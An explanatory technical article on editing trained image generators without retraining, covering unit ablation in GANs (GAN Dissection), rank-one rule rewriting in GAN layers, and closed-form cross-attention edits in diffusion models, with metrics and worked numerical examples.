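# Editing image generators without retraining: unit ablation and rule rewriting in GANs, closed-form concept edits in diffusion models

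## How GANs and text-to-image diffusion models make images, and how an edit is judged

An image generator is a neural network that produces new pictures resembling those in its training data. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which date from 2014, turn a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, guided by a written prompt. Training either kind of model sets millions of numerical weights, which determine, for example, what a church looks like or what colour roses are when the prompt doesn't specify one.

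The usual way to change such behaviour is more training. Since 2018 researchers have also tried finding the part of a trained generator that produces the behaviour and altering it by calculation. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) switched off the internal channels of a GAN that draw an object such as a tree. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) overwrote a single rule in one GAN layer. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) applied the idea to diffusion models with TIME, a method that recomputes the matrices through which text influences the image.

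Judging an edit means checking whether the intended change appears in the images and whether anything else changes with it. If the edit was meant to erase something, judging it also means checking whether that thing stays absent, even when someone asks for it in different words or without words.

### From random numbers to an image in a GAN

A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G maps a random vector z to an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs an estimated probability that the image is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, likened the pair to counterfeiters and police, and wrote the contest as one quantity that D's training pushes up and G's training pushes down:

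E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images x, and the second is over random vectors z. In theory, if both networks have unlimited capacity, training ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and D outputs ½ for every image. Only the generator matters after training.

*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) specifies a face generator layer by layer. It is a good example because the 2018 dissection work studied networks of the same family. The input is 512 random numbers, which the first layer turns into 512 grids of 4 × 4 numbers. The network then alternates between upsampling and convolution. Upsampling doubles the height and width of every grid by copying each number into a 2 × 2 block. Convolution computes a new set of grids. Each number in a new grid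 is a weighted sum of the 3 × 3 neighbourhood around that position in all the incoming grids, passed through a simple nonlinear function. Each new grid has its own set of weights, which is the same at every position. After eight doublings there are 16 grids of 1024 × 1024, and a last layer combines them into three, for red, green and blue.

A layer outputs a stack of grids called its feature map. Each grid is a channel, or unit. A unit at the 16 × 16 stage of this network holds 256 numbers, each corresponding roughly to a 64-pixel square of the final picture, so the unit is a coarse map over the image. For instance, it may have high values where a tree will appear and low values elsewhere.

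We can split the generator in two at some layer. The first half computes the feature map, r = h(z), and the second half computes the image from it, x = f(r). Bau and colleagues point out in *GAN Dissection* that r must contain everything needed to draw the image. Changing r therefore changes the image while z stays the same. Changing a layer's weights instead affects every image the generator makes, because the weights are the same for every z.

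### Denoising under a prompt

Diffusion models have since become dominant. The textbook *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) describes them as the driving force behind today's leading generative systems. Much of the research on editing them uses Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model that follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

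That design first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and reconstructs the image from it. Everything else happens on latents, which saves a great deal of computation. During training, a program adds a known amount of noise ε to a latent, and a network called a U-Net learns to predict that noise. The U-Net shrinks its feature maps to a coarse resolution and then enlarges them again. Its training minimises the squared error

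‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where z_t is the noisy latent at step t, c stands for the prompt, and ε_θ is the U-Net's prediction. (Here z_t is a latent, not the random vector of a GAN.) To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a part by a fixed rule, and repeats. Stable Diffusion 1.4 does this 50 times by default, after which the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the latent into a 512 × 512 image.

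A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a separate text encoder outputs one vector per token, called a text embedding. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the embedding of "roses" in "a pack of blue roses" also contains some information about "blue", and TIME depends on this mixing.

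Text and image meet in the cross-attention layers of the U-Net. For a token with text embedding c, each such layer computes an attention key and an attention value:

K = W_K c  and  V = W_V c

A third matrix computes a query from the image features at each location. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the layer's output O is

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √m),  O = MV

where m is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores every image location against every token. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so that each location's weights are positive and add up to 1. If a prompt had only two tokens, and they scored 2 and 0 at some location after the division by √m, their weights there would be 0.88 and 0.12, and the location would receive 0.88 of the first token's value plus 0.12 of the second's. Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Key-Locked Rank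 One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, sum this up by calling the keys the "Where" pathway and the values the "What" pathway.

W_K and W_V take only text as input, so a given prompt has the same attention keys and values at every denoising step and for every starting noise, while the queries change at each step because the half-finished image changes. Orgad and colleagues chose to edit W_K and W_V for this reason. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, whose W_K and W_V matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's weights.

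One complication is classifier-free guidance, which Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write as

ε_guided = ε_θ(∅) + α (ε_θ(c) − ε_θ(∅))

At each step the U-Net makes one prediction with the prompt c and another with an empty prompt ∅. The model multiplies the difference between them by α (7.5 by default), which exaggerates the text's contribution. The empty prompt also passes through W_K and W_V, so an edit that changes their output for ∅ would affect every image.

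The 2026 textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* still describes this layout, with queries from the image and keys and values from the text, at several resolutions of the U-Net. Some models use a different architecture, the diffusion transformer, which Lu also covers. An edit to W_K and W_V requires a model in which those matrices act only on text.

### A matrix as a store of associations

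The GAN rewriting work and the cross-attention edits both use an older idea, that a matrix can act as a memory. Multiplying a matrix W by an input vector k, called the key, gives a vector v = Wk, called the value, so W "stores" the association between k and v.

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* gives the ideal case. Suppose the keys all have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal, meaning that the product kᵢᵀkⱼ of any two different keys is zero. Then the matrix

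W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

recalls every value without error, because multiplying by kⱼ wipes out every term except vⱼ. Adding a new association takes one more term, and nothing already in the store changes.

Real keys overlap. If two keys of length 1 have a dot product of 0.6, adding a term u kᵀ to shift the output for the first key k by u also shifts the output for the second by 0.6u. At most N keys with N entries each can be mutually orthogonal, but a text encoder can produce far more than N embeddings, so some spillover is unavoidable. Much of the later work on these edits is an attempt to limit it.

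The vocabulary is a trap here, because "key" and "value" also name the two vectors in cross-attention. Tewel and colleagues noticed the clash and switched to "target-input" and "target-output" for the memory sense. Another way out is to speak of memory keys and memory values on one side and attention keys and attention values on the other:

| Matrix | Memory key (input) | Memory value (output) |
|---|---|---|
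| Convolutional layer of a GAN | Features at one location | A small patch of features in the next layer |
| W_K in cross-attention | Text embedding | Attention key |
| W_V in cross-attention | Text embedding | Attention value |

An attention key is thus the memory *value* of W_K, which is confusing enough to be worth reading twice.

### Fine-tuning and closed-form edits

Fine-tuning continues training with a new goal: run the model, measure the error, nudge the weights to reduce it, and repeat, often thousands of times. A closed-form edit computes the new weights from a formula. Kim and Qi give the general problem for erasing a concept as finding the matrix W that minimises

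‖W c_erase − W₀ c_target‖²

Here W₀ is the original matrix, c_erase is the embedding of the unwanted concept, and c_target is the embedding of a guide concept whose output should replace that of the unwanted one, such as "art" for a painter's name. The error is quadratic in the entries of W, so setting its derivative to zero gives linear equations with a closed-form solution.

On its own, the problem has infinitely many solutions, because any matrix that maps this one embedding to the desired output solves it, including matrices that ruin the outputs for every other word. Practical methods therefore add terms that penalise changes elsewhere, and they differ mostly in what those terms protect.

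The closed-form edit took Orgad and colleagues a fraction of a second, while fine-tuning the text encoder towards the same targets took ten minutes. Kim and Qi also say that closed-form methods remove the need for extensive tuning of settings. This seems overstated, because TIME has a setting for how far the matrices may move, and when Orgad and colleagues used it to balance the genders shown for professions, they searched for a separate value for each profession. The 2020 GAN method is partly closed-form, since a formula gives the direction of the weight change and a short optimisation finds its size.

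The formula only minimises an error in the output of one matrix. Many nonlinear layers lie between that output and the picture, and a diffusion model runs the whole network dozens of times. Even an exact solution therefore guarantees nothing about the image, so someone has to generate pictures and check them.

### Scoring an edit

The basic measures of an edit come from work on language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) changed single facts stored in a language model, then tested whether each edit carried over to other phrasings and left other subjects alone. Orgad and colleagues adapted such tests to images. Suppose an edit is meant to make the prompt "a dog" produce green dogs. Efficacy is success on that prompt. Generality is success on related prompts, such as "a puppy" or "a chihuahua". Specificity means that images for neighbouring prompts, such as "a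 cat" or "a wolf", do not change.

To measure this, they generated 24 images for each test prompt and used CLIP as a classifier to assign each image to one of two texts, for example "a puppy" or "a green puppy". The score is the share of images assigned to the desired text. This test is easy to run and repeatable, but CLIP has to pick one of the two texts even for a green smear with no dog in it. CLIP also supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder, so the scorer and the generator might make some of the same mistakes.

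The natural test of an erasure is to count how often the erased object still appears. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) generated 500 images per object and ran ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on them. Such counts need a baseline from the unedited model. ResNet-50 recognised 99.6% of the original Stable Diffusion's French horns but only 15.6% of its cassette players, so a count of zero after an edit is much stronger evidence of erasure for French horns than for cassette players. For nudity, the team used a dedicated detector, NudeNet, on images from 4,703 prompts. GANs like those in *GAN Dissection* take no prompt, so Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with an object class, to measure how much of the picture trees still covered. Despite its name, the "Erasure Success Rate" that Kim and Qi define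 is the share of images in which the classifier *still* finds the erased concept, so lower is better.

Three further measures track the damage elsewhere:

- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, using the averages and spread of features that an image-recognition network computes. Lower means more realistic as a set.
- LPIPS compares two individual images through a network's features. With the same prompt and the same starting noise before and after an edit, it shows how far the picture moved. Zero means no measured difference.
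- The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its text. Higher is better.

These measures can disagree. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists at once, FID on ordinary captions rose only from 14.49 to 15.09, and the CLIP score fell slightly, from 31.32 to 30.08. But LPIPS was 0.30, compared with 0.05 after erasing one artist. The edited model still made realistic pictures that fitted their captions, though they were no longer the same pictures it made before the edit, a change that FID alone would barely have shown.

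All of these numbers also depend on the prompts used. If a classifier finds no French horns among the images generated for "French horn", that shows only that the name no longer produces them. Kim and Qi describe a harder test, which repeats the count with manipulated latents or with prompts that an attacker has optimised to bring the concept back.

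## Finding and switching off the units that draw an object in a GAN

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues asked how the feature maps of a GAN that generates images of churches represent the trees around them. Information about trees might be spread across all 512 units of a layer, or the trees might depend mainly on a small set of units. In the second case, switching off that set should remove the trees and leave the church intact.

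The team used Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. The photographs had no labels, so the networks received no information about which pixels showed a tree.

### Matching units to objects

The first step looks for units whose activity coincides with an object. A unit's map is coarse (8 × 8 numbers at layer 4, where many of the experiments take place, for a 256 × 256 image), so the method enlarges it to the size of the picture and applies a threshold. That gives a mask of the pixels where the unit is strongly active. A segmentation network then labels the generated image, which gives a second mask, of the pixels that show the object. The score for unit u and object class c is the intersection over union of the two masks:

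IoU(u, c) = E|M_u ∧ S_c| / E|M_u ∨ S_c|

Here M_u is the unit's mask, S_c is the object's mask, and E averages over random vectors z. The numerator counts pixels in both masks, and the denominator counts pixels in at least one. If each mask covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the union has 150 pixels and the IoU is 1/3. For each unit and class, the method picks the threshold that makes the two masks most informative about each other, measured by the ratio of their mutual information to their joint entropy.

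The IoU scores are surprisingly low, probably partly because coarse maps can't follow the outline of a chair leg. A unit that the team singled out in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, across many colours, shapes and viewpoints. A unit counted as a match if its IoU was above 0.05 and its mask labelled more than 75% of pixels correctly.

Units that match objects are concentrated in the middle of the network. In a living-room generator with 14 internal layers, almost no unit in the first layer matched an object. Many units in layers 4 to 7 did, while units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours.

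To test the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers the image patches that most activated each of the 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half the answers used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those units, and for 149 of these, most raters accepted the label as accurate. So the labels are usually right where they exist, but about 60% of the units in this layer had no word that people agreed on.

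In one of the five errors, a unit looked like a sofa unit in its 20 strongest images, which show only its most extreme responses, but over 1,000 images it coincided more often with ceilings. People could also name 47 units that the segmentation network could not, including one that responded to the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of some pictures.

### Why a match need not be a cause

All the units in a layer depend on the same random vector, so two units can both activate where a tree will appear, even if the later layers use only one of them to draw it. The other unit might contribute the shade on the ground and still have a high IoU for trees. Objects also tend to depend on several units jointly, so the generator may still be able to draw an object without its best-matching unit.

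In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examine a GAN that generates kitchens. They could tell images with a large window from images without one with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, by checking whether unit 314's activation exceeded a fixed threshold. But the generator often drew large windows while unit 314 was inactive.

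To test for causes, *GAN Dissection* intervenes in the network. It splits the feature map into a set of units U and the rest, and computes the image with U forced to zero or to a fixed value k:

ablated image: x_a = f(0, r_rest)

inserted image: x_i = f(k, r_rest)

For each unit, k is its average activation at places where the object is present. The average causal effect of U on class c is the difference in how much of the object appears:

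δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

where s_c measures the presence of the object according to the segmentation network. Dividing by the object's usual area makes rare and common objects comparable. Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the picture, 25% with U forced on and 4% with U forced off. The effect is then 0.21, or 2.1 after the division. This number mixes adding with removing, and a set of units could score well mostly by adding trees. For removal, the amount left after ablation matters more.

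There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, so nobody can try them all. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a number between 0 and 1, its degree of intervention, and collected these in a vector α. A partial ablation multiplies the units by 1 − α, and a partial insertion replaces them with αk + (1 − α)r. The search minimises

−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂

The second term penalises large interventions and so favours a small set of units. The initial α is the IoU scores divided by the largest score. Gradient descent then improves α over many random images and locations, clipping every entry to between 0 and 1 after each step. Half of the sampled locations contain the object, and the other half are places where forcing every unit on would produce it. The 20 units with the largest final entries in α become the set for that object.

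This optimisation adjusts only 512 numbers and leaves the generator's weights fixed. The resulting set of units is the same for every image. Zeroing a unit everywhere has the same effect as deleting the weights that connect it to the next layer, so an ablation can be made permanent.

The same segmentation network chooses the units and scores the result, which is a weakness. Bau and colleagues found that it mislabels the distorted images of an older GAN. Still, the effect doesn't depend on the search. In the 2020 follow-up, instead of using α, they took the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees in a church generator. Ablating these units removed 53.3% of tree pixels across 10,000 images.

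### What disappeared and what stayed

In conference rooms, ablating 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which set the team switched off. Tables and chairs, by contrast, became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

Switching off the tree units in generated images of churches removed the trees but left the buildings, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, takes this as strong evidence that the generator processes trees and buildings as separate objects. The feature map may already have held wall features at those positions, or the later layers may have filled the gap from the surroundings. We cannot tell which from the image, and a generated scene has no actual wall behind the trees to compare it with.

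The team also used these results to build a painting program, GANPaint. Each brush, such as the one for domes or the one for grass, controls 20 units. When a user scribbles over part of a generated picture, the program switches those units on or off in that area.

### Why the chairs stay

How easily an object could be removed also depended on the scene. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes, the windows only shrank or became fewer, or a similar-looking object such as a painting took their place.

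Bau and colleagues suggested that the difficulty reflects how much choice the GAN has learned about an object. Chairs define a conference room, so a generator trained on conference rooms has never learned to leave them out. For bedrooms they pointed to building codes that require windows. (The GAN saw only photographs, so what would matter is how regularly windows appear in photographs of bedrooms.)

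*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), a later paper by the same team, fits this idea. It compared the output of church and bedroom generators with their training photographs. Both generators drew too few people, and they omitted large human figures instead of drawing them badly. If a generator often draws a scene without people, removing people should be easy. The comparison is loose, though, because the removal experiment used conference rooms, not churches or bedrooms.

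Another possible explanation is redundancy. The team counted 31 units that matched tables or parts of tables in one layer of the dining-room generator, and 65 that matched sofas in a layer of the living-room generator. If a similar number of units draw chairs in a conference room, switching off 20 would leave enough to draw smaller and sparser chairs, which is what happened. The team switched off 20 units for every object, so objects with more units would look more resistant to removal whether or not they define the scene.

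The two explanations may be the same, since an object that appears in every training photograph could well attract more units. Ablating more and more chair units would help to separate them, as would training a generator on a set of rooms where half have no chairs. *GAN Dissection* shows the effect of ablating increasing numbers of units for trees, but trees are optional in a picture of a church. The "level of choice" idea is plausible, but it rests on a handful of objects and scenes, and the team offered it as a hypothesis.

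### Repairing defective images

GANs also draw artifacts such as stains, holes in walls and half-transparent buildings. To find the units responsible, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most activated each unit of one layer. They flagged 20 of the 512 units in about ten minutes. Ablating these lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Crowd workers judged the repaired image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random units were ablated.

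The FID figures come from 10,000 images that strongly activate the flagged units. These are the images most likely to be defective, so the improvement across all the generator's output must be smaller. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), the record of an invited talk on the same work, gives different numbers for what appears to be the same experiment: an FID of 52.87 before and 32.11 after, and a preference of 79.0%. It doesn't explain the difference, but both sets of numbers support the same conclusion.

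The team also automated the search. For each unit, they took the 10,000 images out of 200,000 that activated it most and computed the FID of that group. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were also on the list people had made by eye.

A different group, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), tested the automatic version in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*. They collected 1,000 visibly defective images from each of three Progressive GANs and compared several ways of choosing units. The table gives the FID after each repair.

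| Units switched off or turned down | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units that match the defects | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| The same, turned down over several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Choosing which units to ablate by FID improved the generated churches and bedrooms but made faces worse, even worse than ablating random units did. Part of the problem is that a unit can have a bad FID without being faulty. One church unit with the fifth-worst score responded to images that looked natural.

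Their own method returns to matching masks. They labelled 2,000 generated images by hand as normal or defective and trained a classifier on them. They then used GradCAM, a standard technique, to find the regions that led the classifier to label an image defective, and scored each unit by its overlap with those regions. Their best version turns the units down rather than off, in one early layer after another. After this repair, people relabelled between 46.8% and 54.5% of the defective images as normal, depending on the generator.

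We can learn more about units from the failures than from the averages. Several units shared each type of artifact, and a list of 20 could miss the relevant ones. For example, switching off the 20 units on either automatic list did not remove a certain texture error, but switching off 15 units chosen by hand did. Other units had no single recognisable subject. Switching off more units shrank a stain in the corner of a church picture but also degraded the trees and the church. Some faces lost their glasses when they were repaired.

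Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, looked for the sources of defects without using labels. They examined single positions within a unit rather than whole units, and counted how often each such entry was above zero over 30,000 random vectors. In three early layers of StyleGAN2, a later GAN, they zeroed the entries that were active in at most 30% of images. On 1,300 defective faces, FID fell from 48.9 to 29.6. Zeroing a random 30% of the active entries in the same layers raised it to 178.0. The method also removed watermarks, a defect that the 2020 rewriting work used to compare ablation with its own kind of edit.

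Silencing rare activations to repair images probably removes unusual pictures along with the broken ones. Choi and colleagues compared the 2,000 faces with the largest number of rare activations to the 2,000 with the fewest. The first group was less realistic but covered more of the variety in real photographs. Its recall, the share of real images that resemble something in the generated set, was 0.48, against 0.22 for the second group. The team measured this on unrepaired images, so how much variety a repair would remove is unknown.

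### How much a single unit explains

Individual units are worth examining because they match concepts better than chance. Bau reports a test on AlexNet, an image classifier, in which a layer's features were rotated, mixing the units but keeping all the information. The layer's units matched 72 different concepts before the rotation and only 18 afterwards. This shows that the units are special directions in that network, but the result may not carry over to GANs because AlexNet is a classifier.

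The best evidence from a GAN comes from *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020). StyleGAN2 uses the random vector to compute a number for each unit, which controls how strongly that unit varies. Wu and colleagues changed these numbers one at a time. In a face generator, 1,871 of 6,048 consistently affected one region of the picture, most often clothes or hair, and in a bedroom generator 421 did. Separate numbers control whether an ear is visible, what shape it has and whether it has an earring. This differs from the result in *GAN Dissection*, because these numbers adjust a detail of an object, and switching off an ear would presumably take many of them. Even among the ten most localised numbers for each region, only four to ten had a meaningful effect.

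Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, objected on theoretical grounds to studying single units, because the activity of many units can be so strongly correlated that one unit means little on its own. They proposed looking for modules, groups of units that one can change without disturbing the rest, and found them by clustering units according to which parts of the image they influence.

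Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied the same issue by stacking the feature maps of all layers and training a linear classifier to label what each pixel of the image shows, such as hair, nose or background. Nonlinear classifiers did only slightly better, with a relative gap of at most 3.5% for most generators and under 8% for the other two. An object class therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of all units, or a weighted sum of their activations. This suggests that a list of units only roughly approximates how the generator represents an object, because units can contribute to different degrees. It doesn't prove that the information is spread widely, since the weights could be concentrated on a few units.

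This criticism applies less to *GAN Dissection* than its pictures of individual units suggest. Its causal experiments always switch off sets of units, because Bau and colleagues had found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. The criticism applies mainly to the paper's labels for single units.

### Adding doors

Bau and colleagues also tested insertion by forcing the 20 units that cause doors in the church generator to their door values at a single position of the feature map. On a wall, this produced a door whose size, orientation and style suited the building, even though the forced values were the same every time. Insertion worked best where there was already a window, and it produced nothing in the sky or on a tree. In 2020 Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every map position in 10,000 images, choosing the door units by IoU alone, and found the same pattern.

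Bau and colleagues measured how much the attempt to add a door at layer 4 changed each later layer, relative to that layer's normal activity. The initially small change grew through the later layers and peaked at layer 12. It affected the last feature layers more near buildings than near trees or sky. So later layers can cancel a door introduced at an earlier layer, which the team describes as a veto.

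Besserve and colleagues point out that forcing internal values can put a network into a state that no random vector would produce, and its output may then fall outside anything it learned to draw. Door values in the middle of sky features probably create such a state, because each value is normal for its unit but the combination with the surroundings is not. The later layers may draw a door only when wall features and door features occur together, which would keep doors out of the sky without any rule about sky. Besserve and colleagues recommend copying the values of a whole group of units from another generated image. Those values have at least occurred together, though they may still not fit the surroundings.

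Bau and colleagues listed the missing door among their unanswered questions because they had seen the signal fade but not how the later layers suppress it. Switching units on and off changes a layer's input but not the weights that determine what the layer does with it.

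## Rewriting one rule in a GAN layer

A generator trained on photographs of churches draws domes on some of its towers. Switching off the dome units might remove the domes, but it wouldn't control what replaces them. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau and colleagues changed the weights of one layer so that the features that used to produce a dome produce a spire instead. They call this rewriting a rule, where a rule is any regular connection between a context and what the generator draws there, such as a certain kind of tower ending in a dome or a table near a bright window having a reflection.

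Bau and colleagues change a rule by editing the weights of a single layer. They measure the error in that layer's output, not in the picture, and let the weights move only in a direction given by a formula. They also tried fine-tuning the whole generator to reproduce a few generated pictures altered by hand, with a second term in the error to keep all other pictures as they were. With about 30 million weights to adjust, the generator quickly fitted the examples but did not extend the change properly to new pictures.

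### Deriving the direction

In a layer with 512 input units and 256 output units, each memory key is a list of 512 numbers, and each memory value, a 3 × 3 patch of output features, is a list of 2,304. The layer's weights form a matrix W with 2,304 rows and 512 columns.

Treating a layer as a memory makes sense only if a key means roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Bau and colleagues found that one key tends to match similar places in different images. When they set all of a feature map to zero except a small patch, the generator usually produced the same object as in the full image. This worked best for feature maps 6 to 11 in StyleGAN2 and for the fourth and later ones in Progressive GAN. In other feature maps, neighbouring positions depend more on each other.

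Now suppose that W₀, the original matrix, stores many pairs of keys and values as accurately as one matrix can. That means it minimises the total squared error, Σ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

W₀C = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, where C = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ

The matrix C summarizes which directions the keys often point in and which of their entries tend to be large together.

A user wants the key k* to produce a new value v*. The new matrix W₁ should still minimise the same total error, but it must satisfy W₁k* = v* exactly. This is a constrained least-squares problem, and the constraint adds one term with an unknown vector Λ:

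W₁C = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W₀ leaves (W₁ − W₀)C = Λk*ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C then gives the update:

W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ, where d = C⁻¹k*

This is a rank-one update, a column Λ times a row dᵀ. In the purely linear case the constraint also determines Λ:

Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (dᵀk*)

The numerator is the change the user wants in the output for k*. For any other key k, the output moves by that change multiplied by dᵀk / dᵀk*. This ratio therefore fully describes the side effect on k, at least in the matrix's output.

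The formula for d depends only on k* and C, so computing d does not require knowing the values the layer has stored. C can be computed once for a given layer and reused for every edit.

The update can be derived without assuming that training optimised W₀ to recall a list of pairs. That assumption is doubtful, because a GAN's generator is trained against a discriminator. We get the same update if we look for the matrix W₁ that meets the constraint while changing the existing outputs as little as possible, measured by Σ‖(W₁ − W₀)kᵢ‖².

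### A worked example of interference

A simple layer might have only two input units and two keys, "dome" at (1, 0) and "tower" at (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so an update along the dome key itself would also change the output for "tower" by 60% as much as it changes the output for "dome".

The formula avoids this. Adding up the two products kkᵀ gives a matrix C with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and C⁻¹ times the dome key is

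d = (1, −0.75)

The dot product of d with "dome" is 1, so the edit has its full effect there. Its dot product with "tower" is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so the tower's output doesn't change.

Now add a third key, "roof", at (0.8, 0.6). There are only two dimensions, so no direction can be perpendicular to both "tower" and "roof". The new C gives a d proportional to (1, −0.96), and some interference is back:

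| Key | Updating along the key itself | Along d, with two keys | Along d, with three keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dome (1, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tower (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 0% | −17% |
| Roof (0.8, 0.6) | 80% | (not stored) | 22% |

The minus sign means that the tower's output moves away from the new value. These shifts are much smaller than those in the first column. The total disturbance to "tower" and "roof", measured as a sum of squares, falls from 1.00 to 0.08, and no other direction gives a lower total.

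A real layer is in the position of the three-key example, because it receives far more keys than it has input units.

The formula minimises the total over all keys, so common keys count for more than rare ones. If "roof" appeared ten times as often as "tower", the shift for "roof" would fall from 22% to 5%, while the shift for "tower" would grow from −17% to −40%. Such an edit should therefore do most of its damage to things the generator rarely draws, and an average over random images will barely show that damage.

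### Finding the size of the change

A layer in a real generator does more than multiply by a matrix. StyleGAN2 also rescales the features according to the random vector, adds biases, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The user specifies the output f(k*; W) after all these steps, and no simple formula gives the Λ that produces it.

The direction d is still usable, because it concerns only the input to the matrix. Bau and colleagues therefore keep d from the linear theory and search for Λ by gradient descent, minimising

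‖v* − f(k*; W₀ + Λdᵀ)‖

For the layer described above, the search covers 2,304 numbers instead of the 1.18 million in the full matrix. The team preferred a variant, projected gradient descent, which adjusts all the layer's weights freely but discards the part of the change outside the allowed direction every ten steps. One edit takes about 2,000 steps, or roughly eight seconds on a single graphics card.

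Most objects also cover more than one position of the feature map, so replacing a dome may involve several keys, each with its own direction. The update then has a higher rank. The edit that turned domes into trees had rank 1, the one that turned them into spires had rank 10, and the one that removed glasses from faces had rank 3.

### Copy, paste and context

A person can't write down a list of 512 features, so Bau and colleagues built an interface that collects keys and values from generated pictures. In one example, the user wants horses to wear hats:

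1. **Copy.** The user paints over a rider's helmet in one picture. The program reads the output features of the chosen layer in that area, and these become the target value.
2. **Paste.** The user places the helmet on a horse's head in another picture. The input features at that place become the key that should now produce the helmet.
3. **Context.** The user marks the heads of several other horses. The program uses the features they have in common to compute d.

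The context step determines how far the change generalises. The key from a single horse's head also reflects the horse's colour, its pose and the field behind it, so an edit along that direction might apply only to similar horses. The program first multiplies the keys from the marked positions by C^(−1/2) to even out how much features normally vary in each direction. It then finds the direction that best captures the resulting keys and converts it back. If the user marks only one position, the result is C⁻¹k* again.

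After the edit, horses in different poses and settings wore hats, although no training photograph showed a horse in a hat. An edit can combine two things the generator already produces into something it has never produced. Other edits lengthened horses' tails, removed earrings, and removed trees in front of buildings but not trees beside them.

For each of these extra edits, the team generated 1,000 images and published the twelve with the strongest response to d, so the pictures are not typical output. This is a sensible way to see what an edit does, but it doesn't show how often the edit fails on images with a weaker response.

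### Domes, spires and smiles

Bau and colleagues measured the effects of three edits on 10,000 images. Two edits changed the domes in a StyleGAN2 church generator, one into spires and the other into trees. The third gave open-mouthed smiles to faces generated by another StyleGAN2. They used a segmentation network to count the dome pixels that had changed to the intended class, and a classifier to count smiles. They used LPIPS to measure how much each image changed outside the domes or mouths.

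| Method | Domes to spires | LPIPS | Domes to trees | LPIPS | Smiling faces | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 92.03% | 0.02 | 48.65% | 0.03 | 84.37% | 0.04 |
| Rewriting, direct search for Λ | 80.03% | 0.10 | 59.43% | 0.13 | 87.44% | 0.14 |
| Rewriting, context from one image | 90.14% | 0.04 | 39.72% | 0.03 | 82.12% | 0.05 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.69% | 0.29 | 41.32% | 0.45 | 90.94% | 0.30 |
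| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.16% | 0.36 | 10.16% | 0.31 | 85.78% | 0.40 |
| Copying pixels between images | 69.99% | 0.08 | 46.44% | 0.09 | 94.81% | 0.32 |
| No edit | – | – | – | – | 78.37% | – |

The clearest result is that the edit changed little elsewhere. The "one layer, any direction" method edits a single layer towards the same kind of target but doesn't restrict the change to the direction d, and its LPIPS is about 7 to 15 times as high. Restricting the edit to one layer therefore isn't enough, and most of the benefit comes from also restricting its direction.

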